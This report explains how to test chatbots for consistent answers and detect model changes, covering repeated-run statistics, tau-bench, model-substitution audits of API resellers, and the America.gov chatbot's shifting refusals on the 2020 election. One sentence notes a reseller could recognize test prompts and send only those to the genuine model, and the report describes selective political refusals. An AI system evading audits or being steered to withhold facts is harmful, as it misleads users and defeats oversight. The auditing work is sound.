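This limit, called a one-sided 95 percent confidence bound, is 45 percent after five clean runs, 26 percent after ten, 14 percent after twenty and 5 percent after 59.

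The bound also applies when no right answer appears. New York City's chatbot gave ten of The Markup's staff the wrong answer about housing vouchers, but a chatbot that gets the question right up to about 26 percent of the time could produce the same result. If the one right answer came from the same unchanged chatbot, the count becomes one right answer in eleven, and the bound rises to 36 percent.

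Those eleven answers can't show whether the city changed something between the right answer and the ten wrong ones. If nothing changed, each of the eleven runs was equally likely to produce the one right answer, so the chance that the separate run produced it is 1 in 11, or 9 percent. This is the result of Fisher's exact test, which compares two small groups of outcomes. Researchers usually want a figure below 5 percent before they reject chance as the explanation. If the reporter had asked twice on that separate occasion and received the right answer both times, the figure would have been 1 in 66, or 1.5 percent.

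### How precise a stability figure is

If seven of ten replies agree, the 95 percent confidence interval for how often the chatbot gives that answer is 35 to 93 percent. If 70 of 100 replies agree, the interval narrows to 60 to 79 percent. Asking a question ten times can show that the answer varies, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often the chatbot gives each answer.

Short tests also make chatbots look steadier than they are. When a question has two possible answers, the more common one must make up at least half the replies, and chance usually pushes its share higher. If the chatbot is equally likely to give either answer, that share, the stability figure, averages 69 percent in five runs, 62 percent in ten and 59 percent in twenty. Stability figures from tests of different lengths therefore aren't directly comparable. Pair agreement, the share of pairs of replies that match,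 doesn't have this bias. For the same question, it averages 50 percent regardless of the number of runs.

### Why an average hides instability

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduces pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over all tasks. For a rules chatbot, pass^8 is the chance that eight people who ask the same question all get the right answer.

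The three chatbots below have the same average accuracy.

| Chatbot | Average accuracy | pass^8 | Accuracy on its worst question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time on every question | 95% | 66% | 95% |
| Always right on nine questions in ten, right half the time on the tenth | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| Always right on 19 questions in 20, always wrong on the twentieth | 95% | 95% | 0% |

For the chatbot with scattered errors, pass^8 is 0.95^8, or 66 percent. For the one with a single unstable question in ten, it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5^8, or 90 percent.

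The chatbot with the highest pass^8 still misinforms everyone who asks the one question it gets wrong. That fault is easy to find and fix, though, whereas a chatbot with scattered errors could mislead anyone and might pass a short test on any single question. Testers should publish the success rate for each question alongside the overall figure.

A tester has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate for that question is the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. With eight right answers in ten and k = 2, this is 28 ÷ 45, or 62 percent. Squaring the observed 80 percent gives 64 percent, but this method overestimates pass^k on average. The tester needs to run each question at least k times and state k with the result, because pass^k falls as k grows unless the chatbot gets each question either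 always right or always wrong.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works, but not a shopkeeper who asks a chatbot once and can't check the answer.

### τ-bench and its successors

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k as part of a test for customer-service agents, which are chatbots that can also take actions such as changing a booking. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and editing a database. A second language model plays the customer, following a script. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the agent must refuse and offer to cancel and rebook.

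Each task has only one correct outcome under the policy. A program compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state and, when needed, checks that the replies contain required facts, such as the amount of a refund, so nobody has to judge the wording. This method can still miss a breach of policy, for example if the agent processes the correct return without asking the customer to confirm it.

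The simulated customer words the request differently on each run, so a low pass^k can reflect sensitivity to wording as well as run-to-run inconsistency.

The best agent in 2024, which used GPT-4o, completed 61 percent of retail tasks and 35 percent of airline tasks on average. Its pass^8 on retail, the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts, was below 25 percent. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every retail task, pass^8 would have been only about 2 percent, so it must have completed some tasks reliably and others rarely. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its airline score fell from 33 to 11 percent, but its retail score fell by only about 4 points. This suggests that it had completed most retail tasks by common sense. A test made up of rules that anyone could guess would likewise make a chatbot look better than it is.

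Current models score far higher. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on the English tasks and on a Japanese translation that also adapts names, addresses and prices. Both sets include telecom tasks, which a later version of τ-bench added.

| Model | Language | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | English | 35% | 61% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | English | 87% | 81% | 85% |
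| Qwen3.5-397B | English | 87% | 89% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Japanese | 91% | 85% | 99% |

The tasks have changed since 2024, so the comparison with GPT-4o is rough. The 2026 figures are averages over three runs and don't show how often all three succeeded.

Some of the remaining failures come from flaws in the test. About 10 percent of the airline and retail tasks were impossible or depended on luck. In some, the customer never says which payment card to use, so the agent has to guess. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 95 percent of runs on the 41 English airline tasks that Yano and colleagues left unchanged, but in only 28 percent on the six they later repaired. A flawed question can therefore make a stable chatbot look unstable. Yao and colleagues had looked for such flaws by running each retail task more than 40 times and checking those that almost never succeeded. Testers of a rules chatbot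 can do the same, because a question it always gets wrong may have an error in the answer key.

Yano and colleagues also found that τ-bench's software retried empty replies and left them out of the score if they persisted. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave no usable reply in half its airline runs and still scored 93 percent. Its score fell to 29 percent when the researchers counted those runs as failures.

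A newer part of the benchmark, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the work of a rules chatbot. Its 97 banking tasks require the agent to find the rules by searching 698 documents. Sierra, the customer-service AI company behind the benchmark, reports in *τ-knowledge* that GPT-5.2, the best model in March 2026, completed 25.5 percent of the tasks on one try and 9.3 percent on all four tries. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4 and 20.6 percent. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, lists Qwen3.8 Max highest, at 51.3 percent.

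Poor search explains only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents the right documents directly, the best score was still 39.7 percent. But the average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 actions, so these scores don't predict how often a chatbot will misstate a single rule.

### Other measures of reliability

pass^k counts only successes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, adapted ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety to produce twelve measures in four groups.

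| Group | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Results when nothing has changed | How evenly repeated runs split between success and failure |
| Robustness | Results after rewording or technical faults | Accuracy on reworded instructions ÷ accuracy on the originals |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches results | Whether the agent completes 80% of the tasks it calls 80% certain |
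| Safety | Broken constraints and their severity | Share of tasks with no violation |

Their outcome consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, 0.64 if nine runs in ten succeed, and 0 if half do. The three chatbots that average 95 percent would score 0.81, 0.90 and 1. Because a chatbot that always fails also scores 1, the score should be reported with an accuracy figure. An early preprint contained an error in this calculation, so testers should use the formula from the published version.

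Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. They used 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 airline tasks in which an earlier review had found errors. Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general assistant tasks. Agents that completed a task on one run often failed it on another. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

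Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The rewording measure compares two averages, so it can miss changes that cancel out. The tests also covered only 26 airline tasks, run through a single agent program, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about customer service.

Models can be inconsistent on much easier questions too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 percent.

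Some of that fall is expected, because four independent tries at 97 percent would all succeed only 89 percent of the time. The questions are also harder for models than most easy ones, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so a chatbot that handles only text would avoid most of these errors. Still, a score of 97 percent on a single try doesn't guarantee a dependable answer to any particular question.

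### More questions or more repeats

A tester with time for 500 runs could ask 500 questions once, 50 questions ten times, or something in between. Suppose a chatbot is always right on 80 percent of the questions people ask, always wrong on 10 percent, and right half the time on the remaining 10 percent. Its true accuracy is 85 percent. The uncertainty in the tester's estimate, expressed as a variance, is:

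B ÷ m + W ÷ (m × n)

Here m is the number of questions and n is the number of runs per question. B measures how much accuracy differs between questions. It is the average squared distance of each question's accuracy from 85 percent, or 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.1 × 0.85² + 0.1 × 0.35², which is 0.1025. W measures how much the answers to one question vary. It is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Only the evenly split questions contribute to it, so it is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.025.

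With 500 runs, m × n is always 500, so the second term stays the same. The first term shrinks only if the test includes more questions. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the two terms.

| Test | Margin of error on overall accuracy | Chance that an evenly split question shows both answers | Unstable questions found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, once each | ±3.1 points | 0% | 0 |
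| 250 questions, twice each | ±4.2 points | 50% | 12.5 |
| 100 questions, 5 times each | ±6.4 points | 94% | 9.4 |
| 50 questions, 10 times each | ±9.0 points | 99.8% | 5 |

Asking each question once gives the best estimate of accuracy but can't reveal instability. Asking twice finds the largest number of unstable questions, although it misses half of those in the test, and two conflicting answers are little help in estimating how often the chatbot is wrong. Asking five times finds nearly all the evenly split questions and still leaves room for 100 questions.

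Repeats add little to the estimate of accuracy because they aren't independent evidence about the whole service. If a chatbot has answered a question about tips wrongly nine times, a tenth wrong answer is unsurprising and doesn't help a tester judge its answers about parking permits. A tester who treated the 500 answers to 50 questions as independent would report a margin of error of ±3.1 percentage points, when the true margin is ±9.0. Those 500 answers give as precise an estimate of overall accuracy as about 61 questions asked once each.

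To avoid this mistake, the tester can first calculate each question's accuracy. The margin is then 1.96 times the standard deviation of those figures, divided by the square root of the number of questions. When every question has the same number of runs, this gives practically the same result as clustered standard errors, which Khoeurn and colleagues used on Miller's recommendation in their test of policy questions. Both calculations assume that the questions are a random sample of what people ask, so neither works for the hand-picked set.

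Questions also take time to prepare. Suppose a tester has 40 hours and needs 30 minutes to write and check each entry in the answer key, and two minutes to collect and score each answer. For the same chatbot, 70 questions asked twice would give a margin of ±7.9 points, 60 questions asked five times ±8.3, and 48 questions asked ten times ±9.2. When most of the work goes into the answer key, asking each question five times instead of twice reduces precision only slightly.

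The tester can ask some questions more often than others. If the budget is 500 runs, asking 60 questions five times each uses 300, which leaves enough to ask three high-harm questions, such as whether a landlord may lock out a tenant, another 59 times each. The tester could instead spend the extra runs on questions whose first five answers disagreed. In that case, only the new runs should count towards the error rate, because the tester picked those questions based on their first answers. If the chatbot gets a question wrong 5 percent of the time but one of its first five answers happens to be wrong, the error rate in those five runs will be 20 percent.

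## Watching for change and finding its cause

To learn whether a chatbot's answers have changed since an earlier test, a tester has to ask the same questions again and compare the two sets of answers. The tester also has to separate change over time, or drift, from ordinary inconsistency between runs.

### A monitoring routine

The tester first chooses a panel, a fixed list of perhaps 20 to 30 questions to ask on every test date. The panel should cover several subjects, because a change in the answers on one subject suggests a different cause than a change across all of them. The wording, order, access mode and location should stay the same.

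The next step is to measure a baseline, which shows how much the answers vary in ordinary use. One reasonable plan is to ask every question five times a day on five different days. The tester should compare the answers from those days before going further. If the first day's answers differ from the last day's, the chatbot may be changing during the baseline.

The tester compares each later round with the baseline as well as the previous round. If the share of right answers fell by two percentage points a week, no single week would look unusual beside the one before, but after 25 weeks the share would be down by 50 points. When a rule changes, the tester updates the answer key and starts a new baseline for that question.

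### Comparing two dates with a permutation test

Suppose a tester asks the cash question ten times in March and ten times in April. The chatbot gives the right answer, "no", nine times in March but only four times in April, and answers "yes" the other times. The share of right answers has fallen from 90 to 40 percent.

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. If nothing changed between March and April, the dates on the 20 answers are arbitrary labels, so a computer can shuffle the 13 "no" and 7 "yes" answers and split them into two new groups of ten. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the groups differ by at least five "no" answers, as the March and April answers did.

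This happens in 5.7 percent of shuffles, so by the usual 5 percent standard the tester can't rule out chance. With twice as many runs and the same shares, 18 of 20 right in March and 8 of 20 in April, the figure falls to 0.2 percent. (With two possible answers and one question, this is Fisher's exact test again. The shuffling method also works for several outcome codes and for whole panels.)

A panel of questions can reveal a change that no single question shows. In this invented example, the tester asks six questions five times each on every test date.

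| Question | Right in March | Right in April | Difference | Shuffles with a difference this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing cash | 5 | 2 | 3 | 17% |
| Housing vouchers | 4 | 1 | 3 | 21% |
| Restaurant trash | 3 | 4 | 1 | 100% |
| Withholding rent | 0 | 2 | 2 | 44% |
| Workers' tips | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Locking out a tenant | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Whole panel | 22 | 19 | 9 | 4.5% |

For the last row, the computer shuffles each question's ten answers between the two dates, without mixing questions, and adds up the sizes of the six differences. Only 4.5 percent of shuffles give a total of nine or more. Gains on one question can cancel losses on another in overall accuracy, but not in this total, because it ignores the direction of each difference.

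Shuffling single answers assumes that they are independent. Answers from the same day may not be, for instance if they all came from one stored reply or one misconfigured server. It is safer to calculate one figure for each day and shuffle the days, as Vasilyev did with a month of answers from public chat pages, but this requires more days of data. Six days can be assigned to two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even the most extreme result has a 10 percent probability of occurring by chance. With five days in each group there are 252 ways, and the lowest possible probability is 0.8 percent.

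### False alarms

A tester who uses the 5 percent standard accepts a false alarm in up to one test out of 20 when nothing has changed. With one test a week, that is up to 2.6 false alarms a year on average (52 × 0.05). At that rate, the chance of a year without any is about 7 percent if the tests are independent. Testing each of 25 questions separately every week would produce up to 65 false alarms a year on average.

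The panel result of 4.5 percent is weak evidence if it comes from a weekly series, because a tester can expect two or three such results a year even from a chatbot that never changes.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the standard by the number of tests. For 52 tests, 5 percent becomes about 0.1 percent. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year at or below 5 percent, but the tester misses more real changes. With ten runs on each date, a question that was right every time in March must fall to two right answers or fewer for the change to count. With five runs on each date, no result for a single question can meet the standard, because even a complete reversal has a 0.8 percent probability of occurring by chance.

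A practical compromise is to treat a result below 5 percent as a reason to ask again, with more runs, and to announce a change only if the new answers also differ from the baseline. The second comparison should use different baseline answers from the first, because an unrepresentative set could cause a false alarm both times.

More frequent checks need a stricter standard. At the 5 percent significance level, an hourly test would give about 438 false alarms a year. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) compared successive periods every hour and counted a change only when the difference was both at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms.

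### Tests made to detect a changed model

The panel shows whether answers about rules have changed. Researchers have also built tests that check whether the model behind a service has changed, and these aren't limited to questions about rules. Most target companies that resell access to a model and could save money by substituting a cheaper one.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a general method for checking whether a service's replies differ from those of a trusted copy of the model. It collects about ten replies from each source to each of 20 to 25 prompts, compares them character by character, and checks whether replies from different sources match less often than replies from the same source. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave replies that differed from those of the published model. The same method can detect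 change over time if the trusted replies come from the same service at an earlier date.

Four later methods reduce the cost or detect smaller changes:

- **Rank-based.** Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ask the service each of 100 questions once and ask their own copy of the model each question 100 times. They then rank the service's reply among the 100 by how predictable its words are. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from bottom to top.
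- **Log-probability.** Some services report the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each likely next word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x" and track those numbers, which carry far more information than the word itself.
- **Near-tie.** Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two first words are almost exactly tied at temperature zero. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two words disappears from the replies.
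- **Fingerprint.** Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colors. Every model has its favorites, so the counts identify it.

| Test | Access needed | Requests per check | Detection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Reply text; trusted or earlier replies | 200–250 | Median power 77% | Under $1 per check |
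| Rank-based | Reply text; own copy of the model | 100 | Average power 86–90% for harmful hidden instructions, 39–64% for strongly compressed models | 100 requests, plus a machine to run the copy |
| Log-probability | Log-probabilities | 10 | AUC 0.92 | $0.14 a year for one request an hour |
| Near-tie | Reply text; temperature setting | 15 | AUC 0.90 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
| Fingerprint | Reply text; trusted replies | 250 | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models | $0.003–0.048 per check |

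The table doesn't rank the tests, because its detection figures measure different things. Power is the share of real changes that a test detects, and the rank-based figures average power over every possible mixture of the claimed model and a substitute. AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some changes were also harder to detect than others. The fingerprint test was used to recognize an entirely different model, while the near-tie and log-probability tests were tried on changes as small as a single step of extra training. On the same set of small changes, Model Equality Testing scored 0.67 and the log-probability method scored 0.92. Model Equality Testing would have cost $146 a year on the same schedule.

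In live use, the log-probability method flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 services in just over four months. All but three affected open-weight models. The method detected no changes in the 19 OpenAI services, which supports the advice to use snapshots. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to share details. The near-tie method flagged eight changes among 53 services in 23 days. A public notice from the provider Together AI confirmed one of them, saying that it now sent requests for an old Mistral model to a newer one.

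### Which of them work on a public chat page

The log-probability method doesn't work on chat pages, because they don't display log-probabilities. Even among API services, only 23 percent of those that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned them. The near-tie method needs a temperature setting, which chat pages lack and many of the newest models no longer accept. The rank-based test needs a copy of the model running under the same conditions, and outsiders rarely know what those conditions are.

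The two remaining methods compare only text. A tester could use either on a chat page by treating the page's earlier replies as the reference, though neither research team tried this. Collecting 250 replies by hand would take a day or more. A city's chatbot might also decline to pick a color because the request is unrelated to city services, and if it always declined, the tester would have nothing to compare. For most people testing a public page, the panel of rules questions is the better method.

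Even when a model test works, a flag doesn't always mean that the model has changed. Zhu and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing flagged one service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. Once they restored the space, the test flagged it only about a fifth of the time. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its instructions or settings. Minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, triggered a flag in up to 31 percent of checks for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and more often for some other models. Larger changes, such as giving the model a persona, triggered one every time for GPT-6 Sol.

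Passing the test also proves little. *Model Equality Testing* compares only the replies it collects. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied its test to unofficial resellers, therefore warns against treating a pass as proof that a reseller supplies the right model. A reseller could also recognize the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

For an operator with API access, the cheap tests are a good early warning. If they detect a change, that is a reason to run the rules panel immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled date. But they can't replace the panel, because the model can change without affecting any answer about rules, and a new web page can reverse an answer without any change to the model.

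### Finding the cause

Once a change is established, its pattern offers clues about where it came from.

| Cause | What it looks like from outside | Operator record that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Two answers mixed within the same hour, in about the same proportions on every date | Repeated runs with the same model, instructions and passages |
| Model change | A step on one date across unrelated subjects, often with a new length or style | Model version logged with each reply |
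| System-prompt change | A step on one date in one type of reply, such as new refusals with a common phrase | Dated history of the system prompt |
| Document change | A step in one subject only, often with different links | Publishing log and the passages retrieved for each reply |
| Routing | Two styles of answer at the same time, perhaps depending on account or place | Name of the model that handled each request |
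| Caching | Word-for-word repeats, then a sudden switch | Time each reply was stored and reused |

In the invented panel, accuracy fell most on the questions about cash and housing vouchers, while the answers on tips and lockouts stayed correct. This is evidence against a general decline. The tester would next compare the links in the March and April replies. If the April replies cite a new page, the ranking of passages may have shifted.

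A stricter filter produces the same refusals as a new system prompt, so the operator should keep a dated history of both. Routing between models is also easy to confuse with random sampling within one model. If 70 percent of requests go to a model that is always right and 30 percent to one that is always wrong, the results on any single question look the same as those from one model that is wrong 30 percent of the time. Putting two unrelated questions in the same message can distinguish the two cases. With routing, 70 percent of replies get both questions right, 30 percent get both wrong, and none are mixed. With one model whose two answers vary independently, 49 percent get both right, 9 percent get both wrong, and 42 percent get one right and one wrong.

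Real models are less clear-cut, but a strong link between two unrelated answers, or between the answer and the length of the reply, still points to routing. An auditor who has reference replies from the likely models can also estimate the share of requests each one handles. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, the estimate for an even split was typically off by about six percentage points after 250 requests.

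To check for a cache, the tester can ask the same question again after a longer wait. Slightly rewording the question may also bypass the cache, but it can change which passages the chatbot retrieves, so a different answer could have either cause.

Operators can miss these faults even when they have all the records. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's replies worse and went unnoticed for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, ten runs of a question would have included fewer than two affected replies on average. They also cite three incidents that year in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a faulty update for the third.

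### America.gov

The US government launched America.gov, a chatbot for questions about federal services, on 29 September 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and purchasing, operates it. The chatbot draws its answers from about 29,000 government websites and runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*.

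Reporters immediately asked it about the 2020 presidential election, which President Trump falsely claims to have won. The fullest account of what followed is Lotz's *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (2026), published by the news site Axios. The table adds the Associated Press's experience, as Stan relays it, and a report by the news agency AFP, which The Straits Times published as *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

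| When | Who asked | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, after launch | Axios and other outlets | Joe Biden won in 2020 |
| 29 September, while Trump was still speaking at the launch | Associated Press | Began to refuse "political questions" |
| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | Lotz | Refused to say who won |
| 30 September | Lotz's colleague in Arkansas | Biden won |
| 30 September | AFP | Refused a question about fraud in 2020 that it had answered the day before |
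| 30 September, by the time Axios published that afternoon | Lotz | Biden won |

In *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*, Katz (2026) also dates the first refusals to launch day. A tester who asked only at launch and on the afternoon of 30 September would have found no change.

The reports support several explanations. According to the headline of *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026), the White House made the chatbot stop answering. AFP considered it unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. New instructions would fit part of the pattern. The refusals shared the phrase "I do not provide political commentary". They were also selective, since the chatbot still told AFP on the same day that official data didn't support Trump's claim of the "worst inflation" ever under Biden. The rest of the refusal sentence differed between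 Axios and AFP, which suggests that a model was writing it from an instruction rather than a filter returning fixed text. But that instruction could have been there from the start, and a single permanent change can't explain why the answers came back.

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel agency, gave Lotz more innocent possibilities. One was that a question about a disputed election may be so close to the model's threshold for refusing political questions that whether it gets an answer is random. That would explain answers and refusals on the same morning. It fits less well with Lotz's experience, because the chatbot also refused questions about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and about Barack Obama's birthplace. Still, three refusals in a row would not be rare if each question had an even chance of being refused.

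Nesting also pointed out that Gemini and Grok may respond to such questions differently. If one refused and the other answered, the response would depend on which model received the request, which nobody outside could see. One person could then get several refusals while a colleague got answers.

Caching could also have made the cause harder to identify. America.gov says it may keep some answers for up to two hours, so after a change, some people could have kept getting old replies for that long while others got new ones. But a two-hour cache can't by itself have kept an answer in use from launch day until the next morning, and the published accounts give precise times for too few replies to test this explanation. The wording of the question may also have mattered. In Florida, another Axios journalist got different responses when asking plainly who won and when asking what federal sources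 say, though this too may have been chance.

The White House told Axios that the site "will continue to be updated" to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) dates this statement to launch day, before the refusals that Lotz and AFP got on 30 September. The statement doesn't show whether the chatbot's instructions were changed. The GSA didn't immediately answer Axios's questions about the chatbot's guardrails, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't share its internal instructions. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, thought chance might be responsible but that the guardrails could also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

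Outsiders could not determine the cause, but repeated questions would have shown whether the refusals were more than chance. Every three hours, a tester could have asked the election question ten times, each in a fresh session, and asked the inflation question as a comparison. The three-hour gap would have kept stored replies from lasting into the next round. Ten answers in one round and five refusals out of ten in the next would have a 3 percent probability by chance. Finding the cause would require the history of the system prompt and filters, a record of which model handled each request, and the times at which replies were stored.

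These reports concern political facts and don't show how consistently America.gov explains a benefit or a passport rule. An instruction to avoid political commentary might not affect those answers, or it might keep the site from answering a question about a benefit that politicians are arguing over. The next version, planned for early 2027, is meant to let people complete applications and renewals on the site, including enrollment in Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over.

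## Deciding whether the chatbot is good enough, and what to fix

A test may show that a chatbot answers nine in ten questions correctly, but the operator still has to decide whether to release it, repair it or shut it down. That depends on how much harm the wrong answers do and what help people would get without the chatbot.

### GOV.UK Chat's 90 percent

The Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat in two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest benchmark to 90 percent, which the service attributes to its data scientists and to better models.

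Subject experts and automated tools count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance. Many of the "inaccurate" answers dealt with only part of the question, so a 90 percent accuracy rate doesn't mean that one user in ten reads something false. The rate also leaves out questions the chatbot doesn't answer. It answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope, so if 90 percent of those answers are accurate, about 79 in every 100 such questions get an accurate answer.

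The chatbot launched in May 2026. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which speaks for British taxpayers who can't afford an adviser, then tried it on common tax questions and found it less reliable than 90 percent. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers:

| Question | Answer | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Do I need a tax return for £5,000 of bank interest? | Gave the £10,000 threshold and other reasons a return might be due | Comprehensive and useful |
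| Is there capital gains tax if I give a house to my sister? | No | Wrong: the law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value |
| Must I repay my winter fuel payment if my pension is £33,000? | No | Misleading: it depends on total taxable income |

The group hasn't published a count of right and wrong answers, so its tests can't replace the official figure. But they show why an average is a poor basis for the decision. Someone who gives away a house because of the second answer could face a large tax bill, even if the chatbot is 90 percent accurate across all topics. An operator could accept the average and still stop the chatbot from answering questions about gifts of property.

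### Mitoyo's 99 percent

Mitoyo, a Japanese city of about 59,000 people, set a much stricter standard. Its residents sort their waste into 18 categories, and the rules differ among the seven former towns that make up the city. In June 2023 the city began a trial of a ChatGPT-based chatbot that told residents how and when to put out their waste.

*自治体の生成AI利活用* (Tsuda, 2024), an article on Japanese local governments' use of generative AI, describes a city that wanted its chatbot to be 99 percent accurate. The chatbot got 61 percent right, and the city stopped the trial in early July. After corrections, a newer model and a switch to a conversational format, it reached 94.1 percent in a second trial that autumn. The city then gave up on a full launch. An official told Tsuda by phone that contractors collect the waste, so anything short of 100 percent would cause trouble.

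Between the two trials, city officials had explained their reasoning more fully to visiting councillors from Tokyo. The councillors' report, the Sumida City Assembly's *地域産業都市委員会行政調査報告書* (2023), records that the city received five to ten telephone inquiries about waste a day. At 90 percent accuracy, the officials expected about one wrong answer every two days. Ten inquiries a day would mean one every day. A resident who followed a wrong answer would put waste out on the wrong day, and the collectors would leave it behind with a yellow card. The resident, the contractor and the city's staff would then all have to sort out the problem. Someone would also have to watch for errors, so the chatbot would probably create more work than it saved.

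This is a sensible way to choose a threshold because it starts from what happens after a wrong answer. Its weakness is that the officials gave no figure for how often their own staff were right. They also recognized that some errors were harmless. For example, the chatbot told people to take white food trays to a supermarket's recycling box, but the city wanted them put out with plastics. The officials were inclined to count such answers as correct, and a test that counted them as errors could reject a useful chatbot.

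### How often staff are right

Auditors in the United States and Canada have tested tax staff much as one would test a chatbot. TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026) describes 91 unannounced visits to walk-in tax offices in 2025, where employees of the Treasury's inspector general asked one of three set questions each time. They received full assistance on 61 visits, but the answer was wrong on 28 of those (46 percent). On another 19 visits, an employee gave an incomplete or inaccurate answer in a brief exchange, often at the front desk. With those included, 47 of 80 visits (59 percent) produced a poor answer.

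Twenty of the 28 wrong answers were about whether someone can recover their share of a joint refund that went towards a spouse's old tax debt. TIGTA doesn't state how many visitors asked this question, so readers can't calculate its error rate. But other visitors got right answers from the same agency that season, so human staff are also inconsistent.

Telephone staff did far better in a different kind of review. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone Lines* (2026) covers 200 recordings of real calls. Service was poor on 52 (26 percent), mostly because of dropped calls and long holds. The auditors found only 14 instances of inaccurate information.

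The same contrast appeared in Canada. In early 2025, the Auditor General's staff asked general questions in 167 test calls to the Canada Revenue Agency. The Auditor General's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, published that October, put accuracy at 17 percent for individual taxes, 56 percent for benefits and 54 percent for business taxes, whereas the agency's own reviewers had reported 94 percent.

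The agency explained the gap by the mix of questions. About 80 percent of its calls concern the caller's own file, and staff handle those better. The Canada Revenue Agency's briefing material, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), gives the 94 percent figure for those calls in one place and for all the calls it reviewed in another. If the figure covers all reviewed calls, the mix can't be the whole explanation. Even if every answer about a caller's own file was right and 56 percent of the general answers were, the best of the auditors' three results, the total would be only 91 percent. The agency's reviewers must then have marked more generously than the auditors or heard easier general questions.

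The auditors also tried Charlie, the agency's chatbot at the time. It answered two of six questions correctly, while other public AI tools answered five of six, according to the committee's transcript on openparliament.ca. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, told the committee that Charlie contained only general information about personal income tax, although the auditors had also asked about business taxes. Escoto reported that Charlie gave scripted replies, so its failures probably came from gaps in coverage rather than random variation. The agency has since put a generative chatbot on its web pages.

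| Service | Basis of the figure | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| US walk-in tax offices | 61 test visits with set questions | 54% |
| US tax phone lines | 200 recordings of real calls | About 93% without inaccurate information |
| Canadian tax phone lines | Test calls with general questions | 17–56% |
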